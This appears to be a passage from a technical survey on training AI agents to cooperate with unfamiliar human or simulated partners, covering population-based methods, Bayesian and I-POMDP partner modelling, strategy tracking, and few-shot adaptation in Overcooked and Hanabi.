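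In those tests, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents, earning ten cents per dish. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or the imitation-trained agent (p < 0.001 in each case). They did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, though only narrowly to the imitation-trained agent (p = 0.047).

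Strouse and colleagues had a third as many recordings as Carroll and colleagues, which may have put the imitation-trained agent at a disadvantage. But they report that their imitations performed better than Carroll's in three kitchens and worse in two, so the smaller dataset probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The partners' range of skill was essential. The table shows the average number of deliveries in longer simulated games, with and without the less skilled copies in the training population.

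| Test partner | Trained with all three copies | Trained with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An Alice trained only with expert partners apparently learns to rely on them. Varying the partners' network architectures as well did not improve on the standard method.

Adding more self-play runs to the population helped up to a point. Paired with the imitation of human play, Alice made 8.4 deliveries when the population came from four runs, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Going from 32 to 128 quadrupled the number of partners to train, but the gain was well within the variation between runs. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

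### Rewarding partners for being different

Random seeds are an inefficient way to collect conventions because many runs settle on the same one. If a task has m conventions and each run is equally likely to settle on any of them, collecting all of them takes on average

m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

runs. That is about 8 runs for 4 conventions and 91 for 24, which is the number of ways to send four agents to four different destinations.

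Teiletche and colleagues observed such duplication in a task where two agents have to meet at any one of four landmarks. They ran five experiments, each with four self-play runs. The four runs covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one experiment all four chose the same landmark. Chance alone is enough to explain the average, since four random picks would cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7 landmarks, though they describe the result as a collapse in diversity.

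Later methods therefore reward partners for differing from each other. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) trains the K partners together and averages their action probabilities in each situation. It then adds a bonus to the partners' reward, proportional to the entropy of that average:

H(π̄) = −Σ π̄(a) log π̄(a), where π̄(a) = (1/K) × Σ πₖ(a).

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is fifty-fifty and they get the full bonus. They would also get it if each chose between left and right by coin toss at every step, so the bonus can produce random partners instead of partners with different strategies.

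MEP also changes how often Alice meets each partner. It ranks the partners from the one she does best with to the one she does worst with, and draws each with a probability that increases with its rank. If the probability is proportional to the rank, the lone server in the example above appears in 10/55 or 18% of episodes for as long as Alice fails with him, which is above the 15% at which the flexible policy becomes better.

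CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), targets incompatibility directly. It trains partners one after another, and each new partner maximises

J(π, π) − λ J(π, π*) + μ J_mixed(π, π*).

Here π* is the earlier partner with whom the new one scores best, and λ and μ are fixed weights. The first term rewards doing well in self-play, and the second penalises compatibility with π*. On their own, these two terms would encourage sabotage, because a partner could learn to recognise strangers and fail on purpose. The third term prevents this. The new partner starts a game with π*, and at a random moment a copy of the new partner replaces π*. Only the reward after the switch counts, so the new partner has to leave the kitchen in a state where it can still do well.

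In CoMeDi's user study in Overcooked, its agent was the only one to beat 3.25, the average score of people playing with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

Diversity objectives increase the computation needed to train each additional partner. In Fictitious Co-Play, the self-play runs are independent, so a designer can run them in parallel, and total computation grows in proportion to their number. CoMeDi has to train its partners in sequence and compare each with all its predecessors. A population of K partners therefore requires K(K − 1)/2 pairings, or 6 for 4 partners and 496 for 32, and CoMeDi has to evaluate each pairing repeatedly as the new partner learns.

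*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that fits a generative model to an existing population of simulated partners and draws new training partners from it. GAMMA can also adjust the model with a small amount of human play.

### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues argue that diversity measures based on movements or action probabilities can count two cooks as having different strategies when both only carry onions but take different routes. Their method, PopGen, starts from written descriptions instead.

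A large language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads a description of the task and proposes about twice as many behaviours as needed, such as specialising in taking onions to the pot. It also assigns each one a probability, because prompting for probabilities encourages unusual answers. In response to a second request, it merges the proposals into the best set.

The model then turns each description into a short program that controls a partner. PopGen runs the program in the task, and a model that can read images judges how often the partner behaves as described. If the partner does so in too few episodes, Gemini 3 Pro diagnoses the problem and the first model rewrites the program. After up to five attempts, partners matched their descriptions in 66% of test episodes, up from 57% after the first attempt.

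Writing a program took about 8 seconds on average. The alternative, having the language model write a reward function and training a partner on it, took 48 minutes and produced partners that followed their descriptions less faithfully.

Alice then trained with four of these frozen programs for four million steps in Overcooked. Teiletche and colleagues tested Alice in four tasks, each with four hand-written partners that were not used in training. The table gives the average rewards in Overcooked, where the pair earned points for intermediate steps as well as deliveries.

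| Test partner | PopGen | Self-play population | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions only | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

PopGen had the highest average in all four tasks, although in Overcooked and the landmark task its lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play earned nothing with their worst partner in those two tasks. In the food-gathering and prey-catching tasks, their worst results were closer to PopGen's.

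The zeros in Overcooked arose in the same way as in the example of the ten partners. The self-play partners spent most of their time fetching onions and putting them in the pot, so an Alice trained with them rarely had to do it herself. When she met a partner who only served, both waited beside an empty pot. Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with two of the four partners, but its average across all four was still 41.

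However, this version of Fictitious Co-Play was much weaker than the original. It used 12 partners from four self-play runs, while Strouse and colleagues used 96 from 32 runs. Also, when Teiletche and colleagues watched 20 of the self-play agents play with copies of themselves, serving made up 0% of their actions, to the nearest percent, so these partners had not learned to complete the task. The zeros therefore show how a small and poorly trained population can fail, and Fictitious Co-Play at its original scale might have avoided them.

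PopGen was not reliably robust either. Its average reward with its worst Overcooked partner was 31, with a standard deviation of 45 over five runs, so at least some of the runs must have gone badly. Its average reward also fell from 212 with its training partners to 121 with the test partners. CoMeDi's fell further, from 313 to 86. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of either drop, because each test partner does only part of the task.

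Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct PopGen partners in Overcooked from one to eight, keeping the amount of training fixed and using copies to fill a population of eight. With one or two distinct partners, Alice earned almost nothing with at least one test partner in every run. With three or more, her average reward with the worst test partner rose to as much as 39. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised her average reward over all test partners by 34%, and adding more made little difference.

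That plateau comes at far fewer partners than the 32 self-play runs that Strouse and colleagues needed, which suggests that a few well-chosen partners can replace many whose differences arise by chance. But the kitchen has only a handful of jobs, and each test partner does a fixed subset of them. People also differ in speed, attention and willingness to change jobs, so four programs may not be enough to prepare Alice for them.

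### Is more diversity the answer?

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the kind of diversity matters more than the amount. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents start at the centre of a grid and must reach four different destinations. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, penalises training partners for approaching certain states, which forces them to find other ways to complete the task. The table shows the average scores.

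| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990 | 77 |
| MEP | 960 | 128 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 982 | 957 |

The established population methods lost at least three quarters of their reward with unfamiliar partners, even though the task had only 24 ways to divide up the destinations, all easy to describe. State-Blocked Coordination lost about 3% after the same 30 million training steps as MEP and Fictitious Co-Play. However, Kang and colleagues tuned their method for each environment, and cross-play is only a proxy for play with partners from elsewhere.

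Sheng and Paleja (2026), however, argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that no population can cover all human behaviour, and that training against a broad one may produce "robust but static generalist policies" that are poor at sustaining good teamwork. Their method keeps MEP's diversity bonus but also rewards partners for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. It then rewards Alice for steering the team towards patterns of play that scored well in training.

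They tested it with 30 people, ten playing one-on-one with an agent and 20 playing in pairs with one. The method significantly outscored both MEP and GAMMA in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one of those, a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, single players averaged 251 with it, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. This is modest evidence that Alice should sometimes lead, but it doesn't show that she could do without diverse partners.

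### Partners who never change

Strouse and colleagues froze Alice's training partners so that she would learn to adapt to them rather than expect them to adapt to her. A frozen partner follows a fixed policy, though it can still respond to the state of the kitchen, for instance by walking around her. Training with such partners rewards Alice for either finding a compromise that works tolerably with all of them or identifying her partner once, and both strategies can fail if Bob is learning.

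Training against many partners can teach Alice to compromise. Suppose half of the training partners in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and half always walk anticlockwise. Alice earns 100 if she goes the same way as her partner, 0 if she goes the other way, and 60 if she stays in a corner and avoids the loop. If she cannot tell the partners apart in time, the corner is her best choice, because picking a direction earns only 50 on average. But with a Bob who gives way after a few collisions, she would earn nearly 100 in either direction. She cannot learn this in training, because no partner ever gives way.

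Now suppose she can tell the two types of partner apart, and each lap she watches is four times as likely from one type as from the other. After five consistent laps, the odds are 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. If Bob then changes direction to accommodate her, she needs five contrary laps to return to even odds. An agent is right to be this confident about a frozen partner, and being slow to change its mind does it no harm in training.

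Real players adapt to their partners. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents stick to one direction in Coordination Ring and keep colliding with people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, people learned to stay out of the corner that an agent always used to deliver soup. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this adaptation mainly helps inflexible agents, and that this is why the agent they trained with an imitation of a human partner had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. They also point out that their agent could not learn to take advantage of human adaptation, because the imitation never adapted.

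The later tests give little information about this problem. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, each participant played with a given agent at most once per kitchen, for one minute, which left little time for the two to adjust to each other. Some participants tried, and one complained about chaotic partners: "I could not find a way to adapt to them". PopGen's test partners are fixed programs, so tests with them cannot reveal the problem. A designer could add adaptive partners to the population, but would then have to guess how Bob learns as well as how he cooks.

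## Treating the partner's strategy as a hidden state

A designer who trains Alice against a population hopes that she will learn to recognise her partner. The Bayesian approach turns recognition into an explicit calculation over a list of possible strategies, which researchers call types. Whenever Bob acts, Alice updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) × P(a | h, θ) / Σ over θ′ of b(θ′) × P(a | h, θ′).

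Here b(θ) is her old belief in type θ and b′(θ) is her new one. P(a | h, θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ takes the action a she just saw, given the history h.

Suppose an onion specialist heads for the onions 90% of the time and a server does so 10% of the time. If Alice initially thinks her partner is equally likely to be either, seeing the partner head for the onions once raises her probability that the partner is the specialist to 90%, and seeing it again raises it to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

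A type can also be a learning rule, because the history includes Alice's own actions. If Bob uses fictitious play, P(a | h, θ) is 1 for the best response to his current forecast and 0 for every other action.

Each possible type for Bob gives Alice a different POMDP, and she doesn't know which one she is in. Adding Bob's type to the hidden state, alongside his memory, combines these POMDPs into one.

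### Paying for information

Alice's best action depends on what she might learn from it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the standard equation for the value U of a belief b:

U(b) = max over a of { R(b, a) + γ × Σ over o of P(o | b, a) × U(b′) }.

R(b, a) is the immediate reward she expects from action a. The sum runs over everything she might observe next, and b′ is her belief after observation o. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can still be best if it leads to more informed beliefs.

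Suppose Alice has to choose one of two jobs. She gets 10 points if her choice suits Bob's type and none if it doesn't. She can watch one of his actions first, but she loses 1 point for doing so. If she chooses immediately, she has a 50% chance of being right and expects 5 points. If each type takes its typical action 90% of the time, watching raises her chance of choosing correctly to 90%, so she expects 9 − 1 = 8 points. But if the types differ so little that one action identifies Bob's type only 55% of the time, she expects 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 points from watching and should choose immediately. She can use the same equation to decide when to test Bob, perhaps by leaving an onion on the counter to see if he takes it.

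*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) used this kind of planning to build a computer-controlled sidekick for a cooperative pursuit game. The sidekick keeps a belief about its human ally's intentions. It can ask a question, or wait for the person to reveal a plan, if the information is worth the delay.

### Partners as finite-state controllers

A designer who doesn't know which types to list can consider every strategy up to a certain complexity. A finite-state controller is a simple model of a strategy with limited memory. It has a fixed number of internal states, each of which specifies an action, and a table that gives the next state for each possible observation. Two states are enough for a Bob who always copies Alice's last action, because he only needs to remember that action.

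A deterministic controller with m states, two actions and two observations assigns one of the two actions to each state and one of m next states to each of the 2m pairs of state and observation. There are therefore 2^m × m^(2m) such controllers.

| Internal states | Labelled controllers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 |

Many of these controllers differ only in how their states are numbered, but removing the duplicates cuts the five-state total by a factor of at most 120. If Alice can't see what Bob observes, she also has to track which state each controller is in. Her belief then covers about 1.56 billion possibilities, not counting anything in the kitchen.

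*Bayesian Learning of Other Agents’ Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2016) uses a prior that covers controllers of every size but favours small ones, instead of listing the controllers. The prior generates a controller by filling in its transition table one entry at a time. Each entry points to an existing state with probability proportional to the number of entries already pointing there, or to a new state with probability proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and nine entries filled in, the tenth creates a new state with probability 1/10. The controllers also choose actions at random within each state, with probabilities that Alice has to learn.

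A sampling algorithm then searches for controllers that fit what Alice has observed. It usually changes one transition at a time, but sometimes splits a state or merges two. If Alice sees Bob's behaviour only indirectly, the algorithm also samples what he might have seen and done. After 5,000 iterations it keeps 25 controllers, which become Alice's list of types. She chooses each action using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures.

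Panella and Gmytrasiewicz tested this on three tasks. In the tiger game, players listen for growls to decide which of two doors hides a prize and which hides a tiger. The other agent's true controller had 5 states in this game, 42 in a small maze where the learner chases the other agent, and 36 on a 5 × 5 grid where the learner tries to intercept it. The agents are opponents in the maze and grid tasks, so these tasks test how well the learner can predict another agent, not how well it can cooperate with one.

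In the maze, 256 observations gave the learner about 90% of the benefit of knowing the other agent's true controller, compared with assuming that the agent acted at random. Finding the exact controller was much harder. Even when the learner could see everything the other agent saw and did, its models never reached the full 42 states. But the agent spent less than 1% of its time in more than half of its states, so a smaller controller could predict it almost as well.

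These observations count as partner data. The learner used between 16 and 1,024 of them in the tiger game and between 256 and 16,384 in the other two tasks. With full observations, learning time grew at most in proportion to the amount of data. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz do not report the time per decision. Their learner finishes learning before it plans, and they assume that the other agent's controller stays the same throughout. A fixed controller can still respond to Alice, as the copying Bob does, but the agents in these tests did not adjust their strategies to the learner's.

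Planning can be hard even with a perfect model of Bob. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard if the task has a limited length, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time. If the task has no time limit, exact planning is undecidable. Planning for one agent is still no harder in principle than finding a joint strategy for a team, which is NEXP-complete. But this comparison applies to problems of the same size, and a long list of types makes the single agent's problem much larger.

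### Modelling a partner who models you

A controller can react to Alice, but it has no beliefs about her. An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) lets Bob have beliefs too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define its state as the physical state paired with a model of the other agent. Some of these models are simple predictors, such as finite-state controllers. Others describe a rational agent with its own preferences, observations and beliefs, including beliefs about Alice.

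When Alice acts and receives an observation, she updates her belief as follows:

1. For each possible model of Bob, predict his action by working out what would be best for him given his beliefs.
2. Predict how the two actions change the physical state.
3. Predict what Bob would observe in the new state.
4. Update the beliefs inside the model of Bob, as he would update them himself.
5. Raise or lower the probability of each resulting pair according to how well it predicts Alice's own observation.

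Alice can't see Bob's beliefs, and she can influence them only through actions he observes.

Step 4 can continue forever, because Bob's beliefs may include beliefs about Alice's beliefs about Bob. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a fixed level. A level 0 agent treats the other agent as noise in the environment. A level 1 agent has beliefs about level 0 agents, a level 2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving a problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, a level 3 problem requires solving about 1,000 POMDPs, each of which may be intractable.

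*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the memory and computation needed to store and update beliefs by representing each belief with a random sample of states and models at each level. The method doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

More levels of reasoning help Alice only if she reasons one level above Bob. In the matching game, if Bob uses fictitious play and Alice reasons one level above him, she knows that he will adapt to her, so she can lead. But if Bob also reasons at that higher level, each may stick to a different convention and wait for the other to switch. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent limited to a fixed level can fail to predict a more sophisticated one.

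### Learned substitutes

A neural network can compress a partner's behaviour into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which Alice's policy takes as input. This avoids the need for an explicit list of types. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduces the best-known method of this kind, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), which is designed for agents that can't see what their partners see or do.

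LIAM trains an encoder and a decoder. At each step, the encoder turns Alice's own observations and actions so far into an embedding, from which the decoder learns to reconstruct Bob's current observation and action. The training loss penalises squared error in the predicted observation and low predicted probability for the action Bob took. After training, Alice uses only the encoder, which updates the embedding as she plays and lets her adapt within a single episode.

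Papoudakis and colleagues used ten fixed partner policies in each of three tasks, only one of which was fully cooperative. Alice generally earned more reward with LIAM than with the same learning algorithm alone, and sometimes about as much as an agent that could see its partner's observations and actions. Training requires full records of the partners' play, although the partners in these experiments were simulated. Choosing an action requires one pass through the encoder and one through the policy, so it should take much less computation than planning. But training only with fixed partners doesn't reward the encoder for representing how a partner learns.

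Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, address partners who change. Their method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), assumes that Bob keeps one strategy throughout an interaction and may choose a new one before the next. If zᵢ is his strategy in interaction i and τᵢ is everything Alice experiences during it, then

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(· | zᵢ, τᵢ).

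Bob's next strategy therefore depends on what Alice does. An encoder predicts this strategy from the latest interaction, and a decoder checks the prediction against the states and rewards that Alice encounters next. Alice learns to maximise her reward over the whole series of interactions, so she can accept a loss in one interaction if it leads Bob to a more useful strategy in the next.

Xie and colleagues tested LILI in four simulated environments and in air hockey between two robot arms. The opposing robot aimed each shot away from the place where the learner had last blocked. The learner discovered this rule and used it to draw shots towards the place it could defend best. It learned to do this by maximising reward over many interactions, with no separate reward for influencing the opponent.

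This clearly improves on treating Bob's changes as noise, but it assumes that the latest interaction is enough to predict what he does next. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play. If he has seen Alice take action 1 fifty times, he barely reacts when she takes action 2 once, but if he has seen the two actions almost equally often, the same choice can make him switch. An encoder that sees only the latest interaction can't always distinguish these cases. Xie and colleagues concede that their assumption may fail with partners who use reinforcement learning. Their method also needs partner data, because it learns how a partner changes by playing with that partner repeatedly.

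### Tracking a change of strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines a simulated population with explicit inference. Its method, TALENTS, tries to notice when a partner changes strategy in the middle of a game. The designer prepares it in three stages:

1. Record 500 to 700 games between simulated partners. Train an encoder to summarise 50 steps of play as eight numbers, and a decoder to predict an agent's next 50 actions from that summary.
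2. Group the summaries into clusters, each of which stands for one type of partner. A statistical measure of how well separated the clusters are determines how many to use.
3. In each training episode, pick a cluster and use the decoder to generate a partner of that type. Alice knows which cluster her partner came from, and she learns to favour different actions for different clusters.

With a new partner, Alice doesn't know the cluster and has to infer it. She gives each of the K clusters an equal weight and updates the weights after every action with a rule called fixed share. If cluster c gave probability p_c to the action that Bob took, the rule first multiplies its weight w_c by p_c^η and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then moves each weight part of the way back to equality:

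new w_c = (1 − α) × w_c + α/K.

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1 and α = 0. TALENTS uses η = 0.2, which makes each observation count for less, and α = 0.4, which makes old evidence fade quickly. Alice then acts as if Bob belonged to the cluster with the largest weight. She doesn't hedge between likely clusters or test him, so TALENTS omits the planning that made information valuable in the job example.

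Its developers tested it in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and bonuses for fast service. The table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners when all three agents used the same population of 24 partners, each rewarded for different habits.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
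| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS had a large lead in two kitchens, but in the ring its lead over the directly trained agent was well within the margin of error. It did worse than that agent in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can do the other's job. The developers suggest that many of the generated partners were too unskilled to earn much reward there, which left Alice with little to learn from. These raw scores don't show how much reward Alice lost by not knowing her partner in advance, because they aren't compared with the score of the best response to each partner.

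With only one cluster, Alice has nothing to infer, and she scored 651. She scored 866 with 11 clusters, the number that the statistical measure had recommended, but only 649 with 16. Inferring the partner's cluster can therefore raise the score by about a third, but using too many clusters can cancel the whole gain.

In the human study, 119 people each played a four-minute game with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. Participants also rated it above the directly trained agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. TALENTS was trained without any human recordings. The encoder took four to six hours to train and Alice about 24 hours, on a server with five graphics processors. The paper doesn't give a separate training time for the population or the time per decision, which includes a prediction from every cluster.

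To test the tracking rule, the developers replaced Alice's partner with a different one halfway through a game. Her beliefs moved to the new partner under fixed share but not under an otherwise identical rule that never redistributed weight, and with that rule she earned less in the second half. This is good evidence that Alice can follow a change of strategy, but the developers scheduled the change, so her actions could not have caused or prevented it.

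### Why forgetting is not enough

Fixed share shortens the delay seen in the Coordination Ring example, where a confident Alice was slow to notice that Bob had changed direction. Suppose one stationary type plays action 1 with probability 0.9 and the other plays action 2 with probability 0.9. If Alice sees action 1 twenty times and Bob then switches to action 2, she needs 20 observations of action 2 to return to even odds under Bayes' rule.

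With α = 0.01 and η = 1, fixed share keeps Alice's belief in the less likely type at 0.5% or above. After the same 20 observations, three observations of action 2 are enough for her to consider the second type more likely. With α = 0.1, two are enough. Following real changes faster also makes her react more often to changes that didn't happen, because a stationary partner sometimes takes his less usual action by chance. The probability that he takes it three times in a row is 0.1%, compared with 1% for twice in a row.

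*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* also cites a guarantee for fixed share. Over T steps, with N types and a partner whose behaviour falls into m segments, the total excess loss is at most of the order of

√(T × (m ln N + m ln(T/m))).

The excess loss is Alice's loss minus that of a forecaster who knows in advance when to switch types and which type to use in each segment. If Bob changes only a few times in a long game, the excess loss per step is small. But the loss measures how well Alice predicts Bob's actions, not how much the team earns. Like external regret, it also takes his actions as given, so it ignores how Alice's actions affect his.

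A small change to the matching game shows what can happen when Alice's model ignores her influence on Bob. Suppose matching on action 1 pays 1 and matching on action 2 pays 2. Bob starts with action 1 and then always copies Alice's previous action. Alice considers only the two stationary types and assumes that Bob may switch between them at random, whatever she does. Once she believes that he favours action 1, she expects about 0.9 from playing 1 and about 0.2 from playing 2, so she plays 1. He copies her, which seems to confirm her model, and they earn 1 per round for as long as they play.

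If Alice had switched to action 2, they would have lost 1 in the first round and earned 2 in every round after. No amount of forgetting helps her, because Bob always acts as her model predicts. She would need to include a Bob who copies her among the types she considers. Suppose the only other type is a Bob who always plays 1. In a game of 100 rounds, trying action 2 for two rounds is then worthwhile if she gives the copying type a probability above 2%, because she loses 2 if Bob always plays 1 and gains 98 if he copies her.

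In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize learned embeddings. They accept that a method such as LILI could in principle learn to represent a partner who reasons about Alice, but argue that nothing in its training encourages this. Their method approximates a level 2 I-POMDP by training Alice with partners who already adapt.

### Can the prior include the partner?

Adding one learning rule to the list solves the copying example, but a real Bob could learn in many other ways. Economists have studied what the list would have to contain. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best strategy given those beliefs. They proved that the players eventually predict each other accurately and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no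 player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

The theorem requires that each player's prior not rule out anything that can happen. A prior meets this requirement if it gives positive probability to the partner's true strategy, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Two fictitious players who mismatch forever violate the requirement. Each expects the other to draw actions from a fixed mixture, and every prior over such mixtures that allows for some randomness gives zero probability to endless strict alternation.

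Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good cooperation either. If Alice and Bob both choose by coin toss in every round of the matching game, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each predicts the other as well as possible, but they match only half the time.

A grain of truth is also hard to guarantee when both players learn. Suppose Alice's prior covers every controller with up to three states. To play well against all of them, she has to remember which ones still fit Bob's behaviour, and that can take far more than three states. If Bob's prior has the same limit, it excludes her strategy. If he expands it to include her strategy, his own best strategy may become too complex for her prior to include. Loftin and Oliehoek identified this circular dependence, and simply making both priors larger doesn't remove it.

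In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), John Nachbar proved that this difficulty arises in many repeated games. If both players' priors cover a suitably rich and similar range of strategies, at least one player's best strategy falls outside the range that the other expects. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the underlying self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve in every case. They take some encouragement from Kalai and Lehrer, whose result suggests that nearly optimal play is achievable, but leave open whether it applies to I-POMDPs.

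*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids the obstacle by allowing strategies to consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in certain borderline cases. The paper uses it to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to priors over the class itself. A prior over this class can therefore include a Bob who reasons exactly as Alice does.

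No computer can implement the solution's oracle exactly, though a program can approximate it ever more closely. A Bayesian Alice may also explore too little to discover how Bob would respond to something new. Leike and colleagues obtain convergence to approximate equilibrium by using Thompson sampling instead, in which she repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from her beliefs and acts on it for a while.

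*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) starts from the same problem and presents a framework called MUPI. An ordinary Bayesian Alice predicts the world and treats her own actions as free choices outside it. In MUPI, she also predicts her own future actions, so she is uncertain about herself as well as about Bob. If she believes that Bob may run a similar algorithm, her expectations about her own actions become evidence about his. Meulemans and colleagues show that this permits forms of cooperation that ordinary Bayesian agents can't reach, and that idealised MUPI agents can predict each other consistently. These idealised agents start from a prior over all computable worlds, which no computer can calculate exactly.

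## The cost of adapting to an unfamiliar partner

Most of the methods described so far prepare Alice before she meets Bob. If their first game still goes badly, she can keep learning as they play. But every practice game counts as partner data, so it matters whether she needs ten games or ten million.

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured this in Hanabi. In their test, a designer can first train the learner by any method. During evaluation, the learner plays repeatedly with a partner it has never met and keeps updating its network, while the partner's network stays frozen.

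The agents came from five training methods: Off-Belief Learning, independent Q-learning, value decomposition networks, and versions of the last two with Other-Play added. In independent Q-learning, the simplest method, each agent estimates how many points each of its actions will lead to and treats its partner as part of the environment. Value decomposition trains the two agents' estimates together so that their sum predicts the pair's score.

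Partners had to be strong, meaning that each could score highly with at least one other agent. The researchers also wanted partners who played differently from each other, so they defined the diversity of a group as

D = 1 − (average cross-play score within the group) / 25.

D is 0.8 if five strong partners average only 5 points with one another, and 0 if they all follow the same conventions and score 25 together. The tests used three groups of five strong partners, and the groups differed in diversity.

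### Adaptation regret

An agent can start badly and learn quickly, or start well and never improve. Adaptation regret combines the two in one number. For learner i and partner j over T games, it is

R_T(i, j) = T × C*ⱼ − E[Σ Cᵗᵢⱼ],

where Cᵗᵢⱼ is the score in game t, the sum runs from t = 1 to T, and C*ⱼ is the best score possible with that partner.

Suppose the best possible score with a particular partner is 25 per game. One learner scores 20 in every game, so its regret grows by 5 per game. A second learner scores 5, 10, 15 and 20 in its first four games and 25 in every game after that, so its regret reaches 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 and stops growing. The first learner has less regret through nine games, they tie after ten, and the second has less from then on. Which learner is better therefore depends on how long the partnership will last.

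The best possible score with each partner is hard to find, so Nekoei and colleagues used 25, the maximum in Hanabi, for all of them. This overstates the regret with some partners. If the best possible score with a particular partner were 20, a learner that played the best response from the first game would still have 5 points of regret per game.

### Millions of games

The Off-Belief Learning agent did poorly at first with agents trained by independent Q-learning or value decomposition. It could learn to work with them, but this took millions of games, and the other methods were similarly slow. At ten minutes a game, a million games would take 19 years of continuous play. A million is also about four times the number of human games used to train Clone Bot.

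Agents that were good at zero-shot coordination didn't learn faster. With the most diverse partners, the independent Q-learning and Off-Belief Learning agents started with equal scores. The Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 games, and the Off-Belief Learning agent overtook it only after about 200,000. With the other two groups, the Off-Belief Learning agent had the lower score after 20,000 games, but it had also started much lower. Its final score was the highest of the five, though it was helped by having another Off-Belief Learning agent among the partners. Adding Other-Play to either of the simpler methods made adaptation worse.

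In the evaluation phase, every learner updated its network by independent Q-learning, regardless of how it was originally trained. The comparison is therefore limited to five starting points for the same learning rule, none of which came from training for fast adaptation.

The settings of that rule also mattered. The original Off-Belief Learning setup ran 80 threads with 80 games each, which suits training with unlimited simulated games. Reducing these numbers lets the network update more often per game played. Adaptation improved as they fell to about 20 but worsened at 5 or 10, possibly because the stored games were too similar. Shrinking the store of past games from 100,000 to about 50,000 also helped, as did a slightly higher learning rate.

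The best batch size, which is the number of examples in each update, depended on which agent was adapting to which partner. Smaller batches were consistently better for a Q-learner adapting to an Off-Belief Learning partner, while a moderate size of about 256 was best when the roles were reversed. A designer who doesn't know the partner therefore can't tune the batch size in advance. Even with careful tuning, no method adapted well to a group of partners in fewer than thousands of games. The paper reports neither the computing time for adaptation nor the time per decision.

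These numbers are for agents from 2023. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that R3D2, which learns by self-play but uses a more abstract description of the game and a network suited to it, cooperates with agents trained by completely different algorithms. This is an improvement in how well an agent cooperates with an unfamiliar partner at first, not in how quickly it learns after a poor start.

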